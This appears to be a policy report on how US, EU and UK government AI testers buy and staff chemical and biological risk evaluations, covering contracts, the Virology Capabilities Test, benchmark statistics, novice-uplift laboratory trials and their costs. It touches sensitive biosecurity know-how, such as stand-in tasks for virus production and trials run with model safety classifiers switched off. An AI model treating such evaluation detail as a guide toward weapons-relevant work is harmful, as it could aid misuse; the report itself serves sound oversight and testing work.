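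The database records one order to SecureBio, for $331,800, which took effect on 17 October 2025, 11 months after the deadline for companies to answer NIST's first enquiry. The agreements make later orders faster because they don't require a new competition, but the delay before the first order was longer than the time between many model releases. In spring 2025, NIST warned bidders that it might cancel the purchase if it couldn't get the approvals required under the administration's cost-cutting programme. The first period ended on 17 August 2026, and NIST can extend the agreements a year at a time until August 2030.

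NIST's early requirements for contractors' staff were modest. In 2024 it asked for technical staff with three to five years' experience in biology, chemistry or computing. It also asked for a company record of assessing what advanced models can do in chemistry or biology, but neither requirement covered experience with weapons or defence. The required record also favoured firms that had already worked for AI developers, since few others had tested advanced models by then. Signature Science has sold AI safety services since 2023 and says its market includes both developers and agencies. A firm that works for both can learn a lot about how models fail, but it may hesitate to embarrass a developer that pays it.

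### Europe's tender and Britain's contracts

The European AI Office bought a three-year programme in a single competition. In July 2025 it invited bids, due by 25 August, for about €9 million of technical help with AI safety, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025). The money comes from the EU's Digital Europe Programme. The office divided the work into six lots, one for CBRN risks. An online forum post encouraging AI safety groups to apply, *Your AI safety org could get EU funding*, put the CBRN lot at €1.8 million, or about €600,000 a year.

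FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does AI safety research and red-teaming, won the lot with SecureBio and SaferAI, which works on AI governance and risk modelling. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), its announcement, lists three subcontractors: GovAI for threat modelling, Nemesys Insights for CBRN threats and Equistamp for test engineering. The consortium will hold workshops with the AI Office to agree on threat scenarios and thresholds, then adapt existing tests to them, red-team models and brief the Commission on new developments.

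SecureBio (2026) says it will supply ready-made biology tests, write new ones to fill gaps, run expert baselines and build the software for the tests. The announcement mentions chemical, radiological and nuclear expertise only in connection with Nemesys Insights, and the consortium can't use American nuclear secrets. The European tests will therefore probably be strongest in biology.

SecureBio now supplies test questions to both the US government and the EU. This makes their results easier to compare, because if both use the same questions, they can tell whether they disagree about the model or the test. But a mistake by this one small organisation could mislead both. If British testers reached a different conclusion using questions from another source, the disagreement would be useful evidence.

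UK AISI bought its first sets of questions in separate contracts. In July 2024 DSIT's *AI Safety Institute* (2024) announced the award of a contract for biology benchmarks. According to a notice from AISI, it was worth £400,000 before tax and, despite its title, was meant to produce automated tests for the full range of relevant chemical and biological abilities. A larger tender for a year's work, estimated at £950,000, followed in August 2024. DSIT wanted the supplier to provide the questions and marking, help calibrate automated graders, and support the institute's studies with human participants.

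The award notice for the £950,000 contract lists price as the criterion for choosing the supplier. The institute may have screened the bidders' expertise at an earlier stage. If it didn't, price was a poor basis for the choice, because questions that cover the wrong steps end up costing more than good ones, even if they are cheaper to buy.

In October 2025 the institute published a contract for administering a fund that sources evaluations from outside, in order to "massively increase" the number it can run (AISI 2025). A procurement website's entry for AISI lists the supplier as Smarter Society and the value as £2.3 million. A separate notice on Find a Tender, the government's procurement site, invited suppliers of evaluations and human studies to come forward and estimated the value at £19.5 million. That notice covers chemistry and biology alongside cyber misuse, persuasion, autonomous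 systems and other fields, so the institute may spend only a small part of the money on weapons specialists.

UK AISI's own question sets from 2024 are now mainly of historical interest. In May 2024 the institute reported testing five unnamed models on more than 600 private, expert-written chemistry and biology questions. Several answered about as well as people with PhD-level training. This was news at the time because it suggested that expert knowledge no longer separated chatbots from specialists. The institute has since moved to harder tasks. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares models with PhD-level experts at writing protocols, the step-by-step plans for laboratory work.

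### The Virology Capabilities Test

The ready-made tests that SecureBio will bring to the European AI Office include the Virology Capabilities Test. SecureBio's researchers built it with academic collaborators and reported the first results in April 2025. Dozens of virologists with PhD-level expertise contributed to its 322 questions, which are meant to test virologists' tacit knowledge. The questions deal with practical laboratory problems and often include an image.

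Each virologist in the baseline answered questions matched to their own specialities and could use the internet. They averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3, then one of the strongest models available, scored 43.8% and did better than 94% of the virologists in their own specialities. In August 2025 xAI reported 61% for Grok 4. Models have become much stronger since then, so current scores are probably higher.

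The virologists' low average is partly a result of the marking. Each question lists several statements, and a correct answer must include all the true ones and none of the false ones. If a question has six statements and a virologist judges each correctly 78% of the time, with independent mistakes, the chance of getting the whole question right is 0.78⁶, or about 22.5%. On the same assumptions, o3 would need to judge about 87% of statements correctly to get its score. It is still ahead, but "87% against 78%" is less alarming than "twice as good as the experts", though both describe the same performance.

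The low average could also mean that some of the official answers are wrong, since laboratories have their own habits and good virologists can disagree about why an experiment failed. But if the answers reflected only their writers' habits, the models should have done badly too, because they have no way of learning one scientist's quirks. The models' higher scores suggest that the answers contain something more general. The models might also be picking up on how people write test questions, for instance by choosing the more detailed statements. A tester could check this by giving a model the statements without the question or the image.

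Virologists averaged 22%, so models had already outscored them at 44%. The later rise to 61% shows only that models are improving relative to one another. Governments that want to know how close a model is to a specialist need harder tasks or a different kind of test.

### What the scores can show

Scores on written answers depend on how well the markers agree. UK AISI's tender for automated grader calibration addresses this. Specialists and a program mark the same sample of answers, and the tester adjusts the program until it agrees with the specialists about as often as they agree with each other.

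Raw agreement can be misleading here. If two markers each pass 90% of the answers at random, they will agree 82% of the time, because 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. A program that agrees with a specialist on 85% of such answers is therefore only slightly better than chance. Statisticians correct for this with Cohen's kappa, which divides the agreement beyond chance by the largest possible agreement beyond chance. Here kappa is (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.17, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

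*SciHazard* (2026), a benchmark of scientific misuse, argues that automated markers lack expertise in technical subjects and rely on superficial features of the wording. Its system looks up relevant information, then compares the answer with it point by point. The paper reports that the system's marks came closer to the experts' marks than the alternatives did. The approach is promising, but it still inherits the experts' mistakes. Where the experts disagree, the tester would do better to report the range of marks, because an average hides the most useful information.

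Benchmarks also become less informative as models improve. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, used item response theory, a statistical method that estimates question difficulty and test-taker ability on the same scale. In its simplest form, the information a question gives about a test-taker is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of a right answer. A question that a model gets right half the time gives about five times as much information as one it gets right 95% of the time, and 25 times as much as one it gets right 99% of the time.

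Ellison and colleagues found that many tasks in dual-use biology benchmarks are no longer informative. Recent gains are concentrated in a smaller group of difficult tasks, which still separate the models and which the researchers think may be relevant to real risks. An overall average can understate this progress, since a model that improves only on the hardest tenth of a benchmark will barely raise its total. Testers would learn more from the results on the difficult tasks, and could save specialists' time by retiring the easy ones. The best models still miss a third of the questions in DualChem, so it can measure further improvement, though perhaps not for long.

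Even a well-marked test with hard questions measures only a model's answers, not whether someone could do the practical work of making a weapon. *ChemInsight* goes a little further than most tests by grouping its questions into 50 bundles and giving a depth score for how far a model gets through a task with several steps. Errors accumulate over the steps, so a model that gets each one right 90% of the time will complete ten in a row only about 35% of the time. In a real laboratory, the success rate could be much higher, because a person may notice that a step has failed and ask again, or it could be lower, if the person can't carry out a correct instruction.

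The user's skill with the model matters too. In *LLM novice uplift on dual use in silico biology tasks* (2026), novices with AI models outperformed experts on three of the four biology benchmarks that had an expert baseline. But the models often did better alone than novices did using them, so a model's own score can overstate what a beginner will achieve with it. The tasks were done on a computer, so they don't show how the novices would have done in a laboratory.

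Beginners are also badly placed to catch a model's mistakes. Chemistry World's *Large language models are better than humans at answering chemistry questions* described an early case in which models outscored human chemists on ChemBench, a general chemistry test, but couldn't reliably judge when their own answers were wrong. A novice would probably follow some wrong answers that a chemist would catch.

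A question set shows only whether a model has knowledge that might change the speed, scale, reliability or secrecy of an attempt, or the expertise it requires. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends that testers also work out how much the model changes these factors.

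## Staffing a study of whether AI helps novices

Testers have to watch beginners attempt a task with and without a model's help to measure uplift directly. These studies take far more labour than question sets. Most of the staff supervise or grade and need no knowledge of weapons, but their work is wasted if the few specialists who judge the task get it wrong.

### How such a trial works

The tester recruits volunteers with little laboratory experience and assigns them at random to two groups. One group may use AI models and the internet, and the other only the internet. Both attempt the same harmless stand-in for a dangerous task. Graders decide who succeeded without knowing which group each volunteer was in. The measured uplift is the difference between the groups' success rates.

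In the chocolate example, the tester would give 100 home cooks the same kitchen, draw lots to pick 50 who can use a chatbot, and ask the chocolatier to inspect numbered boxes. Drawing lots spreads the keen cooks across both groups. If the cooks chose for themselves, the keener ones might all choose the chatbot, and the effect of their enthusiasm would look like uplift. The boxes are numbered so that the chocolatier can't tell who used the chatbot and her opinion of chatbots doesn't affect her marks.

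Participants will know whether they have a chatbot. Some of those without one may give up early, and others may try harder to prove they don't need it, so even a well-run trial can't fully separate the effect of the chatbot from the effect of knowing whether they have one.

### Who does the work

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind, with 153 volunteers. It covers most of the roles but not staff hours, so the hours in the table are rough estimates for a trial of that size in which each volunteer attends 39 four-hour laboratory sessions.

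| Role | Work | Estimated hours |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol designers | Choose the stand-in tasks, define success, try the tasks out | 1,500 |
| Specialists on the threat | Judge whether the stand-in resembles the real task | 160 |
| Ethics and biosafety reviewers | Approve the plan and any changes to it | 100 |
| Laboratory supervisors | Keep volunteers safe without helping them | 2,400 |
| Sample couriers | Take samples to the graders without revealing the volunteer's group | 300 |
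| Blinded graders | Measure the samples against the success criteria | 770 |
| Statisticians | Assign the volunteers, plan and run the analysis | 400 |

These figures assume three designers working for three months, ten specialists giving two days each, one supervisor for every ten volunteers, one courier on each shift, and 15 samples per volunteer at 20 minutes each. The figures for reviewers and statisticians are looser guesses. The total is about 5,600 hours. Different assumptions could change the total a lot, but the specialists' share, which is under 3% here, would probably stay small.

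The designers have the hardest job. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, argue from a pilot study at Los Alamos that a stand-in task should have five properties, in this order of importance:

- **Safe:** no likely mistake produces anything hazardous.
- **Resolving:** almost nobody in the internet group can complete it, which leaves room for the AI group to do better.
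- **Representative:** it needs the skills and equipment that the imagined attacker would use.
- **Segmented:** someone who fails at one stage can still attempt the next, so testers learn where people get stuck.
- **Objective:** the result depends as little as possible on an observer's opinion.

The closer a stand-in is to the real task, the more it teaches volunteers how to do that task. Hong and colleagues used low-risk materials that were unrelated from task to task, so that completing all the tasks wouldn't produce anything dangerous.

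As with test questions, a specialist has to confirm that the stand-in task is hard for the same reasons as the real one. This may take only a day or two, though she may not be allowed to explain her judgment. Hong and colleagues consulted an advisory board of experts in virology, biosecurity and national security about their study's design, but their paper doesn't include a rating of how closely each task resembles its dangerous counterpart.

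Reviewers spend few hours on a trial but can delay it for weeks. An ethics board must approve the protocol before the trial starts, and any later changes to it. Hong's team relaxed one requirement on the second day because too few volunteers were passing the warm-up task. A change like that needs a reviewer who answers quickly. A biosafety committee separately checks the materials and the laboratory.

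Trained safety officers watched Hong's volunteers throughout, according to *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial. A supervisor has to prevent accidents without answering questions about the work, even when a beginner is about to ruin three days' effort. At Los Alamos, specialists advised volunteers who were stuck, so the results there reflect the specialists' help as well as the AI's.

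Keeping graders from knowing which group a sample came from takes extra staff. Hong's volunteers gave their samples, labeled with secret codes, to two couriers who took no part in the design, grading or analysis. The graders received samples from both groups in mixed batches, so they couldn't guess a volunteer's group from the timing. An independent statistician assigned the volunteers with a program that uses random numbers published by NIST, and stored the list where the graders and analysts couldn't see it. The analysts wrote their plan and code before they learned who was in which group, so they couldn't choose a method to get the result they wanted.

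### The trial of 2025

From June to August 2025, the volunteers came to a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for four hours every weekday, in the morning or afternoon. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' hands-on experience with the main techniques. They were probably quicker learners than the average person, because the 127 who took a test of nonverbal reasoning averaged about 115, compared with 100 for the general population.

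The 77 volunteers in the AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The 76 in the internet group could use search engines, videos and online textbooks, and read forums but not post on them. The team blocked AI tools for this group, including AI summaries in search engines, and blocked email and messaging so that volunteers could not ask friends for help. All the volunteers had four hours of training in using AI before the team assigned them to groups.

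Volunteers received a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to find a method, work out how to use the equipment, and choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. The five tasks were a warm-up in handling small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), producing a harmless virus, and measuring a quantity of RNA. The team treated growing cells, cloning and virus production as the core series, because together they model how a laboratory makes a virus from its known genetic sequence.

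Before the trial, the team decided that the main outcome would be whether a volunteer completed the whole core sequence. Four of the 77 volunteers with AI did, as did five of the 76 without it.

| Task | Internet only | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes | 78% | 82% | 1.05 |
| Growing cells | 55% | 69% | 1.25 |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% | 0.85 |
| Producing the virus | 12% | 18% | 1.54 |
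| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 1.58 |
| Whole core sequence | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |

None of these differences is statistically significant. For the core sequence, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead, and Active Site notes that one or two lucky volunteers can change such a result.

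The clearest sign of a benefit was in growing cells. Volunteers with AI succeeded about six days earlier on average. Among the 128 volunteers who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 80% of those with AI and 63% of those without it succeeded, a gap that would arise by chance about one time in 40. But the team tested five tasks and didn't adjust for the number of tests. If AI made no difference to any of the tasks, the chance that at least one would show a result this strong is about 12%.

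After seeing how few people had succeeded, the team pooled all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which uses the results of each task to inform the estimates for the others and accounts for differences in volunteers' ability. The team estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The estimated probability of any benefit was about 86%. This is weak evidence that AI helped, because the team chose the analysis after seeing results and the interval includes the possibility of no benefit, but it is better evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not triple a novice's chances.

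The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps into which the team divided the tasks. This is weaker evidence than 22 separate results would be, because people who reached a late step had also passed the earlier ones, so the comparisons largely count the same people again. Still, it suggests that AI helped volunteers get started. In cloning, the volunteers with AI asked for materials sooner, but they didn't ask for the right ones more often, because the models frequently gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents.

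Volunteers in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, the AI group came to see the models as less helpful, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them. People who used the models most were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

### Who ran it and who paid

Active Site, a research nonprofit in Cambridge, ran the trial. Ten of the paper's twelve authors worked there, and eight of the twelve collected the data. Another author, Luca Righetti, worked at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. The money came from the Frontier Model Forum, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, and Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work. The paper lists no government funders.

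The Frontier Model Forum represents companies whose models were tested. It and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the advisory board, which assessed the risks of publishing and authorised publication. Hong and colleagues say that the funders were consulted on the design but had no authority over it. The result suited the companies, but they would have found it hard to distort because the team registered its plan in advance, had an outsider assign the volunteers and published its code. Outsiders would find it harder to rule out that an alarming result would have been published later or in less detail.

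The trial also drew on much the same small group of people as the question sets. Staff from SecureBio, RAND and six AI developers helped design or run it. Jasper Götting, first author on the Virology Capabilities Test paper, sat on the three-person committee that decided which volunteers had attended enough sessions. The advisory board included an Alex Anwyl-Irvine, and AISI credits a contributor of that name in its Frontier AI Trends Report, so British government testers may have had a close view of the work.

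### How many volunteers a trial needs

Before the trial, the team used pilot simulations to predict that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core sequence. About 75 people per group would have been enough to detect that difference. Experts and skilled forecasters in a companion survey expected 12% and 27%. The pilot's predictions were close for growing cells without AI (53% expected, 55% observed) but much too high for cloning (58.5% expected, 18% observed) and virus production (42% expected, 12% observed).

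When success is this rare, a trial needs many more people. If *p*₁ is the success rate without AI and *p*₂ the rate with it, the usual approximation for the number of volunteers in each group is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real difference at 80%, which statisticians call 80% power. For a rise from 6% to 12%, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.0564 + 0.1056) / 0.0036, or about 350 people in each group. With 76 people in each group, the AI group's success rate would have to reach about 21% for the trial to have the same power.

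| Success without AI | Success with AI | Volunteers per group |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 9% | 1,200 |
| 6% | 12% | 350 |
| 6% | 21% | 77 |
| 55% | 69% | 185 |

The last row uses the rates Hong and colleagues observed for growing cells, and their trial was too small to confirm a difference of that size. They used a one-sided test, which looks only for an improvement and needs fewer people (about 280 per group for a rise from 6% to 12%). Even so, they calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core sequence.

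Supervision and grading hours grow in proportion to the number of volunteers. Under the assumptions in the first table, 700 volunteers would require about 10,900 hours of supervision and 3,500 of grading. The designers, specialists, reviewers and statisticians would work about the same hours as before, so the total would rise from 5,600 hours to about 18,000. A laboratory of the same size would have to run five rounds of eight weeks, or 40 weeks without a break, and the organisers would have to recruit 700 beginners who are free for four hours every weekday. If the success rates were 6% and 12%, only about 63 of the 700 would complete the sequence.

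Designers can recruit fewer volunteers if they choose tasks of medium difficulty or record how far each volunteer got. Choosing medium difficulty conflicts with the Los Alamos advice to use a task that almost nobody can complete without AI. That advice works well if AI makes a large difference, but Hong's core sequence was a task of this kind, and nearly everyone in both groups failed it.

Romero-Severson and colleagues argue against testing for statistical significance because people and settings vary too much. They think a study should instead produce a detailed record of where volunteers go wrong and how AI changes what they do. They still want large groups, because rare successes matter. For an attacker with only a 1% chance of giving up after each failure, they suggest at least 100 people in the AI group, so that a success that occurs about once in 100 attempts might show up. But 100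 people would produce at least one such success only about 63% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and without an equally large internet group nobody could tell whether the AI was responsible.

### UK AISI's novice studies

In its Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025, UK AISI reported that people without a scientific background were more likely to write a feasible protocol for recovering a virus with AI than with the internet alone. The odds were 4.7 times as high with AI (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9), a much larger effect than any in Hong's trial.

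Odds are easy to misread, however, because the same ratio can mean different increases in the success rate. If 20% of the internet group wrote a feasible protocol, their odds were 1 to 4, and odds 4.7 times as high would mean about 54% of the AI group succeeded, 2.7 times the internet group's rate. If 50% of the internet group succeeded, the AI group's rate would be 82%, only 1.6 times as high. The institute published neither group's success rate, so outsiders can't tell which example is closer to the actual result.

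This kind of study is cheaper to staff because nobody works in a laboratory. The volunteers need no safety officers, and the specialists spend most of their time on the marking scheme. When AISI marks protocols that models write by themselves, it scores them out of ten, and a score below five means the protocol lacks something essential. Its staff have tested some of the protocols in a laboratory to check that the scores are meaningful. A feasible protocol can still be hard to carry out, and Hong's volunteers had trouble carrying out theirs.

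The institute has also run laboratory studies with novices. It reported that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with a language model, and that those who interacted more with the model were more likely to succeed. It didn't publish the number of volunteers, their success rates or results from a comparison group. Without a comparison, the finding doesn't show uplift, because some beginners in Hong's trial succeeded with only the internet. Hong and colleagues found no link between use and success, and the link the institute reported may have little to do with the model, since persistent people probably ask more questions and succeed more often anyway.

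AISI said it aimed to publish more of this behavioural research. By mid-November 2026, it had listed no later post with a title mentioning novices in a laboratory. Its two chemistry and biology posts that autumn, both from October, are about specialised biological models. One covers whether filtering the models' training data makes them safer, and the other covers whether coding agents can rebuild biological tools from published papers. AISI may have shared the laboratory results privately with ministers or developers, or judged them too sensitive to publish.

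### Los Alamos and OpenAI

In July 2024, Los Alamos and OpenAI announced a study of how AI affects work in a real biology laboratory, to be led by Los Alamos's new AI Risks Technical Assessment Group. According to OpenAI, they planned to test GPT-4o, a model that could process images and produce speech as well as text. A volunteer could in theory point a camera at a failed experiment and ask the model what had gone wrong, as they might ask a supervisor.

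The announcements disagreed about who the volunteers would be. Los Alamos National Laboratory described an assessment of "experts' abilities to perform and troubleshoot a safe protocol", using proxy tasks and materials. According to Axios' *OpenAI partners with Los Alamos to study AI in the lab* (2024), the first experiment would help someone who might not be skilled in molecular biology. This matters because the worry about weapons was mostly about beginners, and a study of experts measures something closer to research productivity. A year later, the laboratory's *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025) described the partnership as a study of how bioscience researchers can use AI safely.

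Romero-Severson and colleagues published the results in December 2025. They recruited ten Los Alamos employees with no laboratory experience and gave five of them ChatGPT with OpenAI's o1 model. Participants had to make harmless bacteria produce a form of insulin, which takes about three days. On the first attempt, three of the five with ChatGPT completed all three days, compared with one of the five without it. If ChatGPT made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would still occur about 26% of the time.

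Volunteers who failed could try again. Four of the five with ChatGPT and three of the five without it eventually finished the laboratory work. The final test, which looked for the insulin itself, was positive for three of those with ChatGPT and two of those without. The researchers call the results consistent with uplift but say the study was too small to establish it.

The researchers dropped the plan to use video and voice after volunteers in early runs found them distracting and fell back on text. The model also confidently told volunteers to press red buttons on machines that had none. The o1 model didn't have this problem, but its answers were so long that some volunteers felt slowed down. Findings like these are arguably the most useful part of the study, because they show a developer where a model fails to help, and ten people are enough to produce them. Romero-Severson and colleagues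 suggest that a model could refuse to give specific instructions for common laboratory equipment, though this would also inconvenience many students.

The arrangement was also cheap for the government's AI testers, who aren't mentioned in the paper. Los Alamos paid for the study from its own research funds, OpenAI supplied access to the models, and all four authors worked at the laboratory. This avoided slow negotiations between departments, but it limited the study to the resources the laboratory chose to provide.

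### Whether full trials are worth running

A harmless task may be a poor guide to a dangerous one. Hong's volunteers didn't have to buy materials, set up a laboratory or join the steps together, and the virus they made is generally simpler to build than influenza. Someone attempting the dangerous task would probably fail more often. But the trial was harder in other ways, because volunteers had only eight weeks and couldn't study at home or ask a friend. These differences affect both groups, so it isn't obvious whether they make the measured uplift too high or too low. AI might help more with planning and purchasing, which the trial left out, than with handling cells.

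The best approach is to test one stage at a time and ask specialists which real obstacle each stage represents. A trial then supports a modest claim, for example that AI helps beginners keep cells alive but not assemble DNA. Officials who want to know whether a novice could complete every stage would have to combine several such claims, and they would need the specialists' judgment again to do so.

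A more damaging problem is that these trials are slow. Hong's volunteers began with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and got GPT-5 only for the last 12 of the 39 sessions. The paper appeared in February 2026, six months after the trial ended. By September 2026 AISI was publishing tests of GPT-6 Astra. A trial with 700 volunteers in the same laboratory would take even longer. Romero-Severson and colleagues concede that nobody can run such studies for every new release.

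A slow trial can still be useful if it finds large uplift, because later models will probably help at least as much. A finding of little uplift goes out of date quickly, so officials shouldn't treat Hong's result as reassurance about the models of late 2026. Active Site wants to repeat the trial regularly, which would show whether uplift is growing. Romero-Severson and colleagues propose one or more large trials, possibly run by a consortium, to find exactly where AI helps people. They propose following these with automated tests of those points, which evaluators could run on every new model.

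Some people doubt that novices are the right group to study. A plausible attacker may have a biology degree, or may get a model to design an experiment and pay a contract laboratory to carry it out, in which case the attacker's own lab skills wouldn't matter. Averages over novices can also mislead. In Hong's internet group, 18% succeeded at cloning and 12% at virus production, so only about 2% would have managed both if the successes had been independent. But 6.6% completed the whole core sequence, which suggests that a few unusually able people accounted for many of the successes. An attacker who persists for years is more likely to resemble them than the average volunteer.

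Novices are still a sensible place to start because they far outnumber trained biologists, so even a small rise in their success rate could add many capable people. They are also easier to recruit. Active Site suggests extending the method to PhD students and to practical skills such as chemical synthesis. But finding hundreds of PhD students who could spend eight weeks on a trial would be very hard, and some would come from the pool that testers need for writing and marking questions. Training novices better in using AI is more practical. Hong's volunteers had four hours of general training, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model.

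The money and effort might be better spent on cheaper tests. Engineers can run a question set on a new model within hours, and a specialist can read transcripts in a week. Hong's volunteers together spent up to 24,000 hours in the laboratory, and the main result was too imprecise to show whether AI had hindered them or doubled their chance of success. A trial also has no value to officials who would demand the same safeguards whatever it found.

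But experts and forecasters who relied on the simpler evidence predicted a much larger effect than the trial found. They expected AI to more than double the success rate, at a time when models were already outscoring virologists on written tests. Only the trial showed how far those scores overstated what a beginner could do with the models. Testers need such a trial from time to time, but not for every release. Between trials, they can run a protocol-writing study like AISI's, which takes far less supervision, or a ten-person pilot like the one at Los Alamos, which can reveal which instructions confuse people. A full trial makes most sense when simpler tests suggest that a model is close to a threshold and the specialists disagree about whether a beginner could use the information it provides.

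## What the specialists cost and why they are scarce

A full trial, a set of questions and one specialist's opinion all cost money. The American and British testers have very different budgets, and some of the specialists they need are hard to get at any price.

### The testers' budgets

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what UK AISI gets, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News in November 2026. Congress didn't guarantee that amount. In the statement explaining its fiscal 2026 spending law, quoted by Federal Budget IQ, Congress set aside "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research but only "up to" $10 million for the centre.

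In April 2026 *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and 25 other organisations, asked Congress to give the centre more money. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts the centre's current budget at $11.0 million, a little above Congress's figure, and the president's request for fiscal 2027 at $28.0 million. The extra money would pay for chemical and biological testing, as well as cybersecurity, the study of Chinese models and assessments of AI progress. The same request would cut total funding for NIST's laboratory programmes from $843.9 million to $729.2 million.

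The Associated Press still gave the old figure in November, five weeks into the fiscal year, so the increase had probably not arrived by then. In June, a House committee advanced a bill that would write the centre into law and authorise funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate law.

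UK AISI can plan further ahead. DSIT (2025), its parent department, budgeted £66 million for the institute in 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years, to maintain its current operations. That budget shrinks after inflation, though the institute expected its chemical and biological tests to grow "hugely". In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). If the institute spent this evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, its budget would rise to £100 million a year. That is about 13 times CAISI's budget at $1.33 to the pound, the rate implied by the Associated Press's comparison.

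The gap in spending on weapons testing may be smaller than these totals suggest. UK AISI's money also pays for work on cyber attacks, persuasion and much else, and neither government's budget document lists chemistry and biology separately. CAISI's $10 million excludes whatever DOE spends on nuclear and classified tests.

### What Britain has paid for tests and trials

British contract notices are a good guide to prices. Most values are what the buyer expected or agreed to pay, so final bills may differ.

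| Work | Value |
|---|---|
| Twelve weeks of research by Gryphon Scientific, early 2024 | £392,487 |
| Eight weeks of work on biology tests for models that use software tools, early 2024 | £235,084 |
| Biology benchmarks and identification of "red line" knowledge | £289,800 |
| Chemistry and biology questions, rubrics, expert baselines and marking | £950,000 |
| A laboratory-based uplift trial | £210,281 |
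| A platform and recruitment for an uplift study | £220,000 |
| Participants for about 20 uplift studies and 20 to 40 studies of AI's effects on people | £5,000,000 |

Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy in Maryland, got its contract without a competition, according to the government procurement site Contracts Finder (2024). Within about two months of its launch, AISI had concluded that only Gryphon could supply the services, "owing to technical reasons". A buyer with one possible supplier has little power over the price. The price of Gryphon's contract is uncertain, because BidStats' *Analysis and Research to support the UK AISI's AI Safety Programmes* (2024) lists what looks like the same award at £268,000. Deloitte bought Gryphon's business later in 2024 and then won the £950,000 contract, so some of the same specialists may have worked on both contracts.

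Gryphon may have written the 600-odd questions on which UK AISI had tested five models by May 2024, since the dates of its contract fit. If it wrote them all for £392,487, they cost about £650 each, but the contract's title, "Analysis and Research", could cover other work. Contracts Finder lists the tests with software tools as another direct award. It is less certain that the £289,800 and £220,000 contracts are the institute's, because Stotles, a procurement website, names a predecessor of DSIT as the buyer.

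Imperial College Projects, a company linked to Imperial College London, ran the laboratory trial, according to Stotles' *Human Uplift Studies*. DSIT wanted a "short research study" in which people with varying knowledge of biology would carry out a task, and it published the award in Find Tender's *Human Uplift Studies* (2024). The study was presumably much smaller than Active Site's. A trial as large as Active Site's takes roughly 5,600 staff hours, so the £210,281 award would pay staff about £38 an hour and leave nothing for volunteers, equipment or materials.

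The volunteers' time can cost more than the staff's. Active Site's 153 volunteers could together spend up to 24,000 hours in the laboratory. Assuming pay of $20 an hour for volunteers and an average of $75 for staff, a trial like this would cost about $480,000 for volunteers and $420,000 for staff. A trial with 700 volunteers, large enough to detect a doubling of a 6% success rate, would cost about $3.5 million on the same assumptions, more than a third of CAISSI's yearly allocation. Only about $24,000 of that would go to the specialists who judge whether the stand-in task resembles the real one, for 160 hours at $150 an hour.

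UK AISI's £5 million contract for participants keeps its uplift studies short, at about four hours per person. Twenty studies averaging 200 people each total 16,000 participant-hours, fewer than Active Site's one trial. Four hours is long enough to test whether a model helps someone write a plan, but hardly long enough to test whether it helps them learn to grow cells.

### What 600 questions would cost

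A simple estimate of a question set's cost is the number of questions times the hours each one takes times the specialists' hourly rate. If each question takes three hours to write and review at $150 an hour, a set the size of DualChem (600 questions) would cost about $270,000.

That leaves out the cost of drafts the reviewers reject, of having other specialists take the test to set the baseline, and of marking the models' answers. The table adds these costs, then the extra costs of a classified set. Every figure is an assumption chosen to show how the costs add up.

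| Item | Specialist hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and reviewing 800 drafts to keep 600, three hours each | 2,400 | $360,000 |
| Expert baseline, three specialists per question, half an hour each | 900 | $135,000 |
| Marking the answers of five models, ten minutes per answer | 500 | $75,000 |
| Management, software and other overheads, at 30% | | $171,000 |
| **Unclassified set** | **3,800** | **$741,000** |
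| Clearances for ten specialists, $6,000 each | | $60,000 |
| A secure room and computers for a year | | $200,000 |
| Six weeks in a laboratory to settle disputed answers | | $60,000 |
| **Classified set** | **3,800** | **$1,061,000** |

The unclassified set costs about $1,235 per question, more than twice the simple estimate. The total is of the same order of magnitude as UK AISI's £950,000 contract (about $1.26 million), which also covered support for studies with human participants. At $1,235 each, CAISI's one recorded order to SecureBio, for $331,800, would have bought about 270 questions. These comparisons can't confirm the assumptions, because the contracts may have covered different work, but they suggest the estimate isn't wildly wrong.

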